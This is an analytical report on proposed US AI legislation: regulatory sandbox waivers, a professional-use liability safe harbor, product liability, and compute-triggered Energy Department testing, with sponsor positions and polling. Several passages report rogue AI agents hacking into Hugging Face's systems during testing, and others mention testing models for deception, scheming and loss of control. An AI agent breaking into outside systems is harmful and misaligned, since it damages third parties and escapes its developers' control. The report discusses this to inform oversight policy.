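A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The Director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not correct the problem. The program would end 12 years after it started.

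Breaking the agreement is also the only ground in the bill for revoking a waiver early, and the company would get at least 30 days to fix the breach. If Wren's assistant began recommending dangerous doses and someone was hurt, Wren would have to notify the government within 72 hours of the incident. But if Wren reported on time and kept to its agreement, the bill doesn't clearly let anyone end the waiver before the two years were up. To be able to end it sooner, an agency would have to write a stopping condition into the agreement at the start.

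While the waiver lasted and Wren kept to the agreement, federal agencies could not fine or prosecute it for breaking the waived rules. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order. State authorities could probably still enforce their own laws, according to Steptoe. Steptoe also found it unclear whether an agency could punish a company after its waiver expired for something it did during the waiver, and whether the protection extends to employees and suppliers. Larch, which supplies the underlying model, might therefore want its own waiver.

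A waiver could also weaken a lawsuit that the bill formally preserves. Injured people who sue often try to prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety rule. With a waiver, Wren could answer that the rule did not apply to it.

### From temporary waivers to repeal

Participating companies would report to OSTP shortly after their waiver began, around its midpoint and before it ended. They would have to describe any harm, any unexpected risks and the waiver's benefits. OSTP would report to Congress every year on who had received waivers, which rules the waivers covered, how many consumers they affected, and what benefits and harms resulted.

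Each May or soon after, OSTP would also send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal. These are supposed to be rules that companies have safely operated without. But the message would also have to list any rule the Director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason," which could include a rule even if no company had ever tested a product without it.

Congress could then act on the list through a joint resolution, under a faster procedure than the one for ordinary bills. A House committee that did not act on the resolution would lose control of it after 10 legislative days, and the House would debate it for at most two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take it up, but the bill does not appear to limit debate on the resolution itself, so they might still be able to block a final vote.

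Lawfare notes that Congress can already overturn recent rules under the Congressional Review Act, while Cruz's bill would cover older rules and allow precise edits. S. 2938 has no fast procedure for changing its compute threshold. If Congress enacted both bills as written, it could repeal a rule hindering AI products more quickly than it could correct an outdated threshold.

### The dispute over the sandbox

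Cruz argues that if the United States loses the AI race, the values built into the technology will be those of governments that use it "to control rather than to liberate." His bill is meant to keep inflexible rules from slowing American developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* collects endorsements from businesses and advocacy groups. Meta praised the sandbox's broad scope, and the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, liked that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators." Americans for Tax Reform hoped it would give Congress a list of bad rules to get rid of. Microsoft said only that it looked forward to working with the committee.

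None of these statements includes an example of a federal rule that has kept a useful AI product off the market. A sandbox could help find such rules, which is probably the best reason to have one. If companies operated for two years without a rule and nobody was harmed, Congress would have some evidence that the rule was unnecessary. But most of that evidence would come from the companies, and a company that wants its waiver renewed has little incentive to look for harm that is slow or hard to notice.

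The AFL-CIO argues that because the United States has no comprehensive AI regulation, the bill would exempt companies from other existing protections and from any AI rules that agencies write later. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, objects that ten years is far longer than any pilot project needs. It adds that agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but not the people at risk. Both points are accurate, but the coalition goes too far in saying that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation," since the bill does not allow waivers of statutes.

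Public Citizen also argues that AI companies' enormous valuations show that regulation is not holding them back. That is a reasonable reply to Meta, but less so to a company like Wren, which would face the same medical rules with far less money.

Cruz told critics that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people using AI would still have to follow the same laws, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. This is true of statutes but not of the waived regulations, since the purpose of a waiver is to let a company do what its competitors may not.

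People who work on AI in medicine were divided over the usefulness of sandboxes, as the title of Fierce Healthcare's *Health AI leaders split on utility of AI regulatory sandboxes* indicates. The Coalition for Health AI called the bill an encouraging step toward building trust in the technology. An agency can also run a narrower trial under its existing powers. Manatt reports that in December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot program to expand access to innovative digital health devices. A company like Wren would have less need for a White House waiver if it could join such a program.

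Other legislation has since included an AI sandbox. In August 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) opposed the one in Title V of the CLARITY Act, arguing that firms could seek exemptions from consumer safety laws merely by stating that they were small businesses testing an "innovative" technology.

### Disclosure in exchange for protection under the RISE Act

Lummis, of Wyoming, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (S. 2081; U.S. Congress, 2025) on June 12, 2025. It would create a liability safe harbor, which protects a firm from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer could instead keep its documents private and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

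The protection applies only when a "learned professional" uses an AI product while serving a client. Such a professional has specialized training and a license, owes duties to clients, and exercises independent judgment when using tools. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) lists physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisors as examples. A developer can be anyone who trains or modifies the product, controls its design, or sells it under their own brand. In the medical example, Larch and Wren are both developers.

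A qualifying developer would be immune from civil liability for "errors" by the product. These include false, misleading or incomplete outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and any failure to do a task the product is claimed to be able to do. Oddly, the foreseeability requirement puts errors a developer should have expected inside the safe harbor, while some unforeseeable ones may fall outside it. This may not matter much in practice, since a person suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable.

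#### What a developer must publish

To qualify, a developer would have to do the following before it deployed the product:

- publish a model card, which describes the sources of the training data, how the developer evaluated the product and how it performed, its intended uses and limitations, and the safeguards against errors
- publish a model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behavior
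- give professionals clear documentation of its known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields in which they should use it

The specification would reveal the most. It includes the system prompt (the hidden text that a model receives before a user's question), any "constitution" or similar document that guided training, and the instructions for the people who rated the model's answers. A developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

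The bill has no exception for security. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) warns that published prompts and known failures could help attackers as well as professionals. The later transparency bill H.R. 8094 avoids this problem by allowing redactions to protect security or public safety.

A company that builds on another's model could have difficulty meeting the conditions. Wren can publish its own system prompt, but the constitution and the rating instructions belong to Larch. If Larch kept them private, Wren might not qualify, even if it was open about its own work. Wren would probably have to choose a supplier partly for its willingness to publish them.

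The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so the standard would rise as companies published more but would be low if most of them published little.

#### Updates and exceptions

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after it deployed a new version or discovered a new and material way the product fails. If it missed this deadline, it would lose its immunity only if the missed update was a proximate cause of harm that occurred after the deadline. If Wren failed to disclose a problem with drug doses, for example, it would still be immune in a case about a misread scan. The bill is more lenient than VentureBeat reported when it wrote that the shield disappears if a developer misses the deadline.

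The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. People could still bring state-law claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside professional use.

The bill set an effective date of December 1, 2025, which has passed. If Congress enacted the bill now without changing that date, it would apply to acts and omissions since then, so developers that had published the required documents in time could gain immunity for errors that had already hurt someone.

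#### The case of a wrong dose

Suppose Wren's assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a doctor prescribes it, and the patient is seriously injured. If the SANDBOX Act were in force and Wren held a waiver, the FDA could not punish Wren for breaking the waived rules, but the patient could still sue both Wren and the doctor.

Under the RISE Act, a suit against Wren would fail if Wren had met the conditions and had not been reckless. The patient could sue the doctor, but would normally have to show that the doctor had been careless. A doctor should notice a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but if the error were subtle enough for a competent doctor to miss, the patient might recover nothing from anyone. The immunity is not limited to suits by clients, so a doctor who had paid the patient probably could not recover the money from Wren. Wren would have no immunity under this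 bill if the patient had used the assistant at home without a doctor.

Congress could also pass both bills, which would combine their protections. A waiver under the SANDBOX Act could not take away a consumer's existing right to sue, but the RISE Act still could. Wren could then be exempt from the FDA's rule and immune from the patient's suit over the same dose.

#### Arguments about the safe harbor

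Lummis's office argues that developers now face lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state legal standards discourage investment. It adds that the bill does not create "blanket immunity," because developers must tell professionals what a product can and cannot do.

This reasoning works best if professionals can compare products and reject the bad ones. A doctor whose hospital has bought a single assistant may not have that choice, and few doctors could judge a model's training from its specification. Protection from lawsuits also gives developers less reason to fix errors, although they would still want to keep their customers.

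The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, advised Lummis's staff on the bill and "tentatively" endorsed it. According to VentureBeat, its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, was concerned that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, even in the riskiest cases, that 30 days could be too long to wait for a disclosure during a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The bill partly addresses excessive redaction by requiring written justifications. Secrecy is hard to prevent in any voluntary scheme, and it matters most when a developer's model could cause a catastrophe, because the bill protects such a developer only from suits over professional services.

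The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opposes both Cruz's and Lummis's bills. Its recommendation *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* claims that the bills function as a moratorium by blocking states from making and enforcing their own AI laws. But the SANDBOX Act has no clause that displaces state law, and it would have OSTP coordinate with similar state programs. The RISE Act does override state law, but only for claims against developers over errors in professional use, so a state could still require a frontier developer to publish a safety plan.

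### Wider liability under the AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937; U.S. Congress, 2025) on September 29, 2025, the same day as S. 2938. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. It defines a developer in almost the same words as S. 2938, but with no minimum amount of training compute. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough that it might cover a program that calculates drug doses with a fixed formula.

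A person could win a case on any of four grounds:

- the developer was careless in designing the product
- the developer was careless about instructions or warnings
- the product did not live up to an express promise
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way

On the last ground, the developer would face strict liability, which applies even if it had taken every possible care. Harm includes injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

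The patient who received the wrong dose could argue that Wren should have added a check to flag doses above a safe maximum. In a case about careless design, the patient would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative like this existed and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Wren could not avoid the suit by publishing a model card, although good warnings might help its defense. It also could not rely on terms that waived users' right to sue, because the bill makes them unenforceable.

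The hospital would count as a "deployer" because it uses or operates the system. A court would dismiss it from the case if Wren was before the court and able to pay, unless the hospital had substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. If Wren had gone bankrupt, the hospital could be liable in its place. Hospitals might therefore prefer to buy from large companies, even when a startup had the better product.

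The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and the period would not start for children until they turned 18. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

The sponsors mainly argue that AI companies release products too quickly because they bear too little of the cost when someone gets hurt. Their one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), says that chatbots have contributed to the deaths of multiple teenagers. Durbin said that letting victims sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind," according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). In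 *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* (Senate Judiciary Committee), the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points out that product liability law already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees potential due-process and fairness problems with this. A developer cannot retroactively redesign a product to meet a standard that did not exist when the product was released. The bill also has no exemption for small or noncommercial developers. Someone who gave away a free program could face strict liability for a defect, which seems hard to justify by pointing to the behavior of large technology companies.

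### Could these bills coexist with S. 2938?

Congress could enact S. 2938 alongside any of the three bills, since none of them would repeal its duties. If it did, Larch would have to comply with the Energy Department's program before it gave Wren access to its model. Wren might have to join too. It would probably count as a covered developer if it had retrained Larch's model heavily enough to "substantially modify" it. Even if Wren hadn't retrained the model, the department could argue that Wren had designed an advanced AI system, because its assistant contains a model above the threshold. Wren would answer that only Larch's model had gone through the large training run.

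Either way, the department's tests would focus on dangers such as weapons, deception and loss of control. They would do little to check whether the assistant recommends the right dose, so S. 2938 would not replace any part of the FDA's work that a sandbox waiver removed.

A sandbox waiver could not lift the duties, release ban or daily fine in S. 2938, because these would be in a statute. But a developer could seek a waiver of the Energy Department's guidance, which the department would probably use to settle questions the bill leaves open, such as what it means to "participate" and whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish. If the department refused the waiver, the developer could appeal to OSTP. The White House could therefore loosen the program considerably without any change to the statute, although a court could still decide that the statute required more.

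The RISE Act would not protect Larch from the daily fine, which punishes a failure to cooperate rather than an error by the model. The two bills could also conflict over secrecy. The Energy Department would give Larch a report on its classified tests, which might reveal a new way the model fails. Larch might have to publish that failure within 30 days to keep its immunity, but it could not lawfully publish classified information. Congress could solve this by letting the department prepare an unclassified summary for the model card.

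The AI LEAD Act is easily compatible with S. 2938, and Blackburn's March 2026 draft combines the Energy Department program with liability rules very similar to the AI LEAD Act's. The AI LEAD Act is much harder to reconcile with the RISE Act. If a doctor used Wren's product and a patient received the wrong dose, the AI LEAD Act would let the patient sue Wren, but the RISE Act would make Wren immune. The RISE Act's immunity is not limited to state-law claims, so Wren could argue that it also blocks the new federal claim. To enact both, Congress would have to specify which one prevails when a professional uses the product.

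## Who backed duties triggered by compute, and for what reasons?

The four bills introduced with a 10^26 threshold all had sponsors from both parties, though few members of Congress signed on. Hawley wanted to hold large technology companies accountable, Blumenthal worried about unsafe products and civil liberties, and Romney's group of senators focused on weapons and cyberattacks. Organizations that fear losing control of AI supported several proposals, as did songwriters, actors and conservative family groups. Hardly any of these supporters explained why training compute should determine which models the rules cover.

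### Sponsors and cosponsors

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats and independents |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran | Jack Reed, Maggie Hassan, Angus King (independent) |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn | Richard Blumenthal |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, March draft (2026) | Marsha Blackburn | None |
| H.R. 8094 (2026) | Mike Lawler | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs |
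| H.R. 9925 (2026) | Jay Obernolte and two others | Lori Trahan and two others |

Hawley and Blumenthal were S. 2938's only supporters in the Senate for almost six months, until Blackburn joined them on March 19, 2026, according to GovInfo's index to the Congressional Record, *BLACKBURN, MARSHA (a Senator from Tennessee)*. The day before, she had released the draft that copies the bill's testing program. On the 19th she also cosponsored the AI LEAD Act and a bill requiring reports on how AI affects jobs. Blackburn sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which is responsible for S. 2938 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026), but neither of the original sponsors does.

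Blackburn's interest in having the Energy Department test AI dates back to at least November 2023, when she introduced the TEST AI Act with four other senators, including Durbin and John Thune, now the Republican majority leader. The bill was meant to improve the government's own capacity to test AI systems, according to her office's *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2023). Supporting that is much easier than supporting a requirement that companies have their systems tested, and Thune has not cosponsored S. 2938.

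### Accountability for technology companies

When Senator Hawley introduced S. 2938, he argued that the risks of "Big Tech" companies' products were growing "unchecked and underreported." He said in his office's announcement that Congress should not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI." He presented testing mainly as a way for Congress and the public to find out what the companies were building.

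A year later, Hawley put more emphasis on who should pay for damage caused by AI. On September 30, 2026, he chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The hearing partly concerned a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Hawley said that AI agents are products, and that people who make one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from antitrust law or give them a role in writing the rules.

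Hawley told the hearing he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, even though the bill he sponsored would have officials prepare options for superintelligence, including nationalization. His support for the tests doesn't depend on an existential threat, because someone concerned only about hospitals and banks would also want to know whether an agent ignores instructions.

In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would hold developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack computers but failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Liability would depend on what the developer knew rather than on how much compute it used. For Hawley, the compute threshold seems to be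 a practical tool that suits a testing program but is not essential to his aim of making companies answer for their products.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with many other Republicans and the White House. Blackburn has tried harder to present her proposals as part of Trump's agenda. Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promotes her draft as protecting children, creators, conservatives and communities while winning the global race for AI supremacy. Testing a model for deception is not an obvious part of any of those aims, so her decision to cosponsor S. 2938 the day after that announcement is better evidence that she wants the testing program for its own sake.

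### Consumer protection and civil liberties

Blumenthal largely shared Hawley's reasons. He said in 2025 that AI companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, and he wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. In September 2026 he also objected to relying on companies' promises, which is a reason to pass a statute whatever its threshold. After Trump called a new safety pledge by technology companies "morally binding," Blumenthal replied that a company could choose to stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

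The sponsors of H.R. 8094 were more concerned with people who use AI or are affected by its decisions. Beyer said biased models might lead to rejected housing or loan applications and bad medical decisions. Jacobs argued that openness would help American developers earn trust and that trust would decide the global AI race. Lawler, the Republican among them, wanted "common-sense guardrails" and also mentioned national security (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026)).

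Training compute is a poor guide to most of the harms Beyer described, because a small model can reject a loan application as unfairly as a large one. This is probably why their bill does not rely on compute alone.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

The text of S. 5616 is the best guide to what worried Romney's group. It required testing only for weapons and cyber risks, leaving out harms that Hawley and Blumenthal emphasized a year later, such as lost jobs and eroded civil liberties. Several sponsors had worked on defense. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee at the time, and King had co-chaired a federal commission on cyber defense. The bill's title referred to preserving American dominance in AI, which the sponsors evidently considered compatible with blocking a dangerous model.

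Some House members have taken up the same concern without a compute trigger. Maloy and Jacobs's ATOMIC Act, for example, would have the Energy Department test for nuclear risks. In KDXU's report, Maloy explains that the department's national laboratories already employ the world's leading experts in nuclear security. This is probably the clearest case any sponsor has made for choosing that department.

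By September 2026, cyberattacks had become the most urgent argument for S. 2938 as well. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to the country's cyber infrastructure. They added that industry-led evaluations were not enough, Solender reports. They had given more space to jobs and civil liberties in their 2025 announcement.

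Ten House members, led by Beyer and including Jacobs, Obernolte and Trahan, made a similar argument that month in a letter to Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and concluded that Congress could not rely on companies' own tests and selective reporting. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* says they asked the House to act on AI oversight immediately and cited dozens of bipartisan bills.

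The Hugging Face breach is a better argument for S. 2938's disclosure duties than for its ban on releasing unevaluated models. The breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, so the ban would not have prevented it. The disclosure duties might have helped, if the department had asked about the agents beforehand and known what to look for.

### Loss of control

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed S. 2938 when Hawley introduced it. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley was right about what it was building, Congress needed to get serious about oversight to protect national security, families and workers. Because the argument is conditional, a senator who doubts the companies' predictions of superintelligence could still accept it. Carson also called the bill a welcome change after a year of debate about whether to do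 away with AI regulation, according to MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers superintelligence a threat to everyone wherever anyone develops it, supported the bill in the institute's November 2025 commentary. The researcher liked that the bill names loss of control and scheming as things to test for. The commentary argues that disclosure would show the government what companies are building in time for it to respond. It also argues that the program would build federal expertise and set a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones," on AI development when necessary. The researcher hoped the program would eventually give the United States more credibility in negotiating international agreements, and suggested that the bill's permanent framework should cover how to verify what other countries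 are doing (MIRI).

Few senators would argue for the bill on those grounds. The AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, also wants the Energy Department to prepare for superintelligence, but it praised Blackburn's version for extending America's competitive advantage. Both groups can support the same tests because each wants better information about the largest models. They might disagree a year later, when the department would have to recommend a permanent system and Congress would have to decide whether to slow development.

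AI-safety groups have also disagreed about how much to accept. When Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026, one safety group said it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft also used the 10^26 threshold, so people who agreed on the threshold could still disagree about what duties it should trigger and whether states should give up their own rules in return.

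In September 2026, a coalition wrote to Thune and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asking that any federal AI law include binding, government-set safety standards, require independent audits, and not broadly override state laws. The signers included AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, consumer organizations such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

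These demands go beyond S. 2938, which has no safety standards for models. The coalition also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. The MIRI commentary had criticized the lack of such examination. The coalition referred to "advanced AI" throughout its demands and did not ask for a specific number of operations.

### What the endorsements cover

In April 2026, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, which includes statements supporting her draft from 22 organizations and a former FBI agent. Only two of the 23 statements mention evaluating AI models, and none mentions training compute.

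Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Network, was the only one to discuss the Energy Department's role, praising the provisions for testing the most advanced systems and collecting data on incidents such as loss of control. The Alliance for Secure AI called the draft's sections on model evaluation, accountability and workforce effects a strong starting point for negotiation, without endorsing every duty in them. ARI praised the draft's attention to families and workers, and Encode AI, another group concerned with AI safety, praised Blackburn's attention to national security. Neither group mentioned the testing program in its statement, though ARI had already welcomed the same program in S. 2938.

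Ten of the 23 supporters represent writers, musicians, filmmakers, publishers or other copyright owners, and they wrote about creators' rights. At least six others emphasized children's safety. These groups had good reasons to support the package even if they had no view about frontier models. The Motion Picture Association said only that it appreciated Blackburn's commitment to intellectual property and responsible innovation and looked forward to more work with her. It didn't mention any provision.

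A large package can still help the testing program in it, because a senator who wants new copyright rules might vote for the whole bill and accept the Energy Department's tests. But the list is almost no evidence that the music industry, for example, would support S. 2938 by itself. These groups could also still accept a compromise that dropped the testing program and kept the parts they care about.

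H.R. 8094 had far fewer listed supporters: ARI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the nonprofit Mental Health America. Jacobs's office named them without giving their reasons. It said the bill would help artists and creators, who can see very little of what developers use as training data, which is probably why the union supported it. SAG-AFTRA would presumably want the same information about a model trained with 10^25 operations if that model had learned from its members' performances. Mental Health America's reason is harder to infer, though the sponsors discussed the danger of misleading output on health.

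ARI's other endorsements suggest that it cares more about getting federal oversight than about how a bill selects models. It has supported S. 2938, which uses compute as its only trigger, and H.R. 8094, which uses compute as one of several. In 2026 it also backed the Future of AI Innovation Act from Blackburn and three other senators, which would set up testbeds and develop voluntary standards (FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*). The AI Policy Network also supported bills with different triggers: Blackburn's draft, which uses a compute threshold, and the ATOMIC Act, which uses a $2 billion investment test.

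Supporters seem to value the narrow coverage that a high threshold provides. Hawley spoke of "the most advanced AI systems," Carson spoke of developers "at the highest level," and Jacobs's office spoke of protecting small companies and researchers. Lawmakers could achieve most of this with a spending test or a compute threshold that rises over time. If Congress replaced the 10^26 threshold with another way to identify the largest developers, few of the bills' supporters would have an obvious reason to object.

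### The 99-1 vote on state AI laws

Supporters of AI regulation can point to the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1, 2025, to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The version of the bill that the House passed in May would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate. Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with him, then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the provision entirely.

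The 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium is weak evidence of support for federal testing. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, though he still wanted lighter regulation and introduced the SANDBOX Act ten weeks later. The moratorium was clearly going to fail by the time of the vote, and some senators probably saw no point in defending it. Only three of the 99 have sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists Blumenthal and Blackburn as the only cosponsors.

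Not everyone in the majority opposed preemption in general. Blackburn has complained about "AI amnesty," but in the same statement she said that a patchwork of state laws had hindered innovation and that Trump was right to ask Congress for federal standards (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Her position is consistent if she objected to the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws without putting federal protections in their place.

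Some lawmakers support federal duties partly because they want preemption. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cosponsored the Great American AI Act draft, arguing that fifty different state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Members who think like Houchin may accept duties on frontier developers in exchange for a single national rulebook. Trahan, who also backed the draft, cited threats to national security, safety and the workforce.

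Senate leaders considered a similar exchange in September 2026. Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, discussed a bill that would have let government auditors test companies' models. It would also have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). All three had voted against the moratorium.

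Some people want compute-triggered duties but also oppose broad preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wrote a state bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. He also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave issues such as fraud and children's safety to the states. A senator could have voted against the moratorium for Fiefia's reasons, or to protect an existing state law on child safety, without wanting the Energy Department to test AI systems.

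### What the public told pollsters

Polls in 2026 found large majorities in favor of mandatory safety rules. A poll reported that June, apparently from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI policy, found that 68 percent of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models (630 KHOW's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026)). Of the measures polled, this is the closest to what S. 2938 would create. Polls from organizations without a position on AI policy are a useful check on this result.

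Those polls found at least as much support. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority agreed, and El Balad's Arabic-language report on the same poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the figure as 86 percent. Asked about the pace of powerful AI, 30 percent wanted to pause and 47 percent wanted to slow down, in both cases to evaluate safety. Another 14 percent preferred the current pace, and 5 percent wanted to speed up.

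The wording of Quinnipiac's question fits S. 2938 poorly, because meeting a standard implies that a model can fail, and the bill doesn't define a passing result. H.R. 9925 fits somewhat better because it provides for independent verification of the largest developers' safeguards.

Poll questions that force a choice are more informative, since almost everyone favors safety when they don't have to weigh it against something else. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending September 20, 2026. Respondents said, by 73 to 23 percent, that it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). This result goes against the administration's emphasis on winning a race. But people who want the country to stay ahead may also want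 safety, and 69 percent told Quinnipiac that competing with China was important.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly less than half gave competition with China that much importance. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). These results fit Hawley's combination of concerns quite well, and they suggest that most Republican voters wouldn't reject a Republican politician's support for testing.

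Three of these polls came after the summer's hacking incidents and AI researchers' public warnings in September, so some of the concern may fade as news coverage does. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill a year earlier, so the polls can't explain why they did. None of the reported questions mentioned the Energy Department or a compute threshold, and most people have presumably never considered whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold.

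It is also uncertain how much AI safety influences people's votes. In one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, someone angry about a data center next door would count toward the 56 percent without having any opinion on testing frontier models. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, which often draw complaints about noise, water and electricity bills.

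### The AI companies' own positions

No major AI developer is known to have endorsed S. 2938, and none is among the named supporters of Blackburn's draft or H.R. 8094. But in September 2026, leaders of some of the largest developers called for slower development and greater oversight. Later that month, technology executives agreed with Trump on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of their models and regular meetings on best practices.

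The voluntary agreement would produce some of the testing that S. 2938 is meant to ensure, but a company could leave the agreement without paying a fine and would not have to give the Energy Department its model weights. A developer willing to let outsiders examine a model may still refuse to hand over everything needed to run it, and the security gaps in S. 2938 make that refusal easier to defend.

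In its proposal for a federal framework, Anthropic accepts using a model's size to decide who has extra duties, as long as smaller businesses are exempt. This does not amount to support for S. 2938, which has no such exemption.

Industry associations have shown more interest in voluntary standards and a uniform national law than in duties triggered by compute. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, along with ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising H.R. 9925, but not the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. This doesn't prove that CCIA opposes the bill, and its president, Matt Schruers, has said that AI needs more oversight. He wants a consistent national approach that companies can follow in every state.

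The preemption clause in H.R. 9925 was originally one of the main reasons a large developer might have had to support the bill. In November 2026, Trahan published a revised outline that would remove that reason by letting more protective state laws stand. The change should please the groups that signed the September letter to the Senate.

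## What did opponents say, and how did supporters answer?

Opponents argued that the bills would let officials hold up new AI models, slow American companies in their competition with China, and put model weights where foreign spies could steal them. Supporters answered that the government cannot oversee frontier models without evidence about them, and that careful testing would help the United States keep its lead. One supporter of S. 2938 criticized it for requiring too little of developers before they release a model.

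### The charge that S. 2938 creates a veto point

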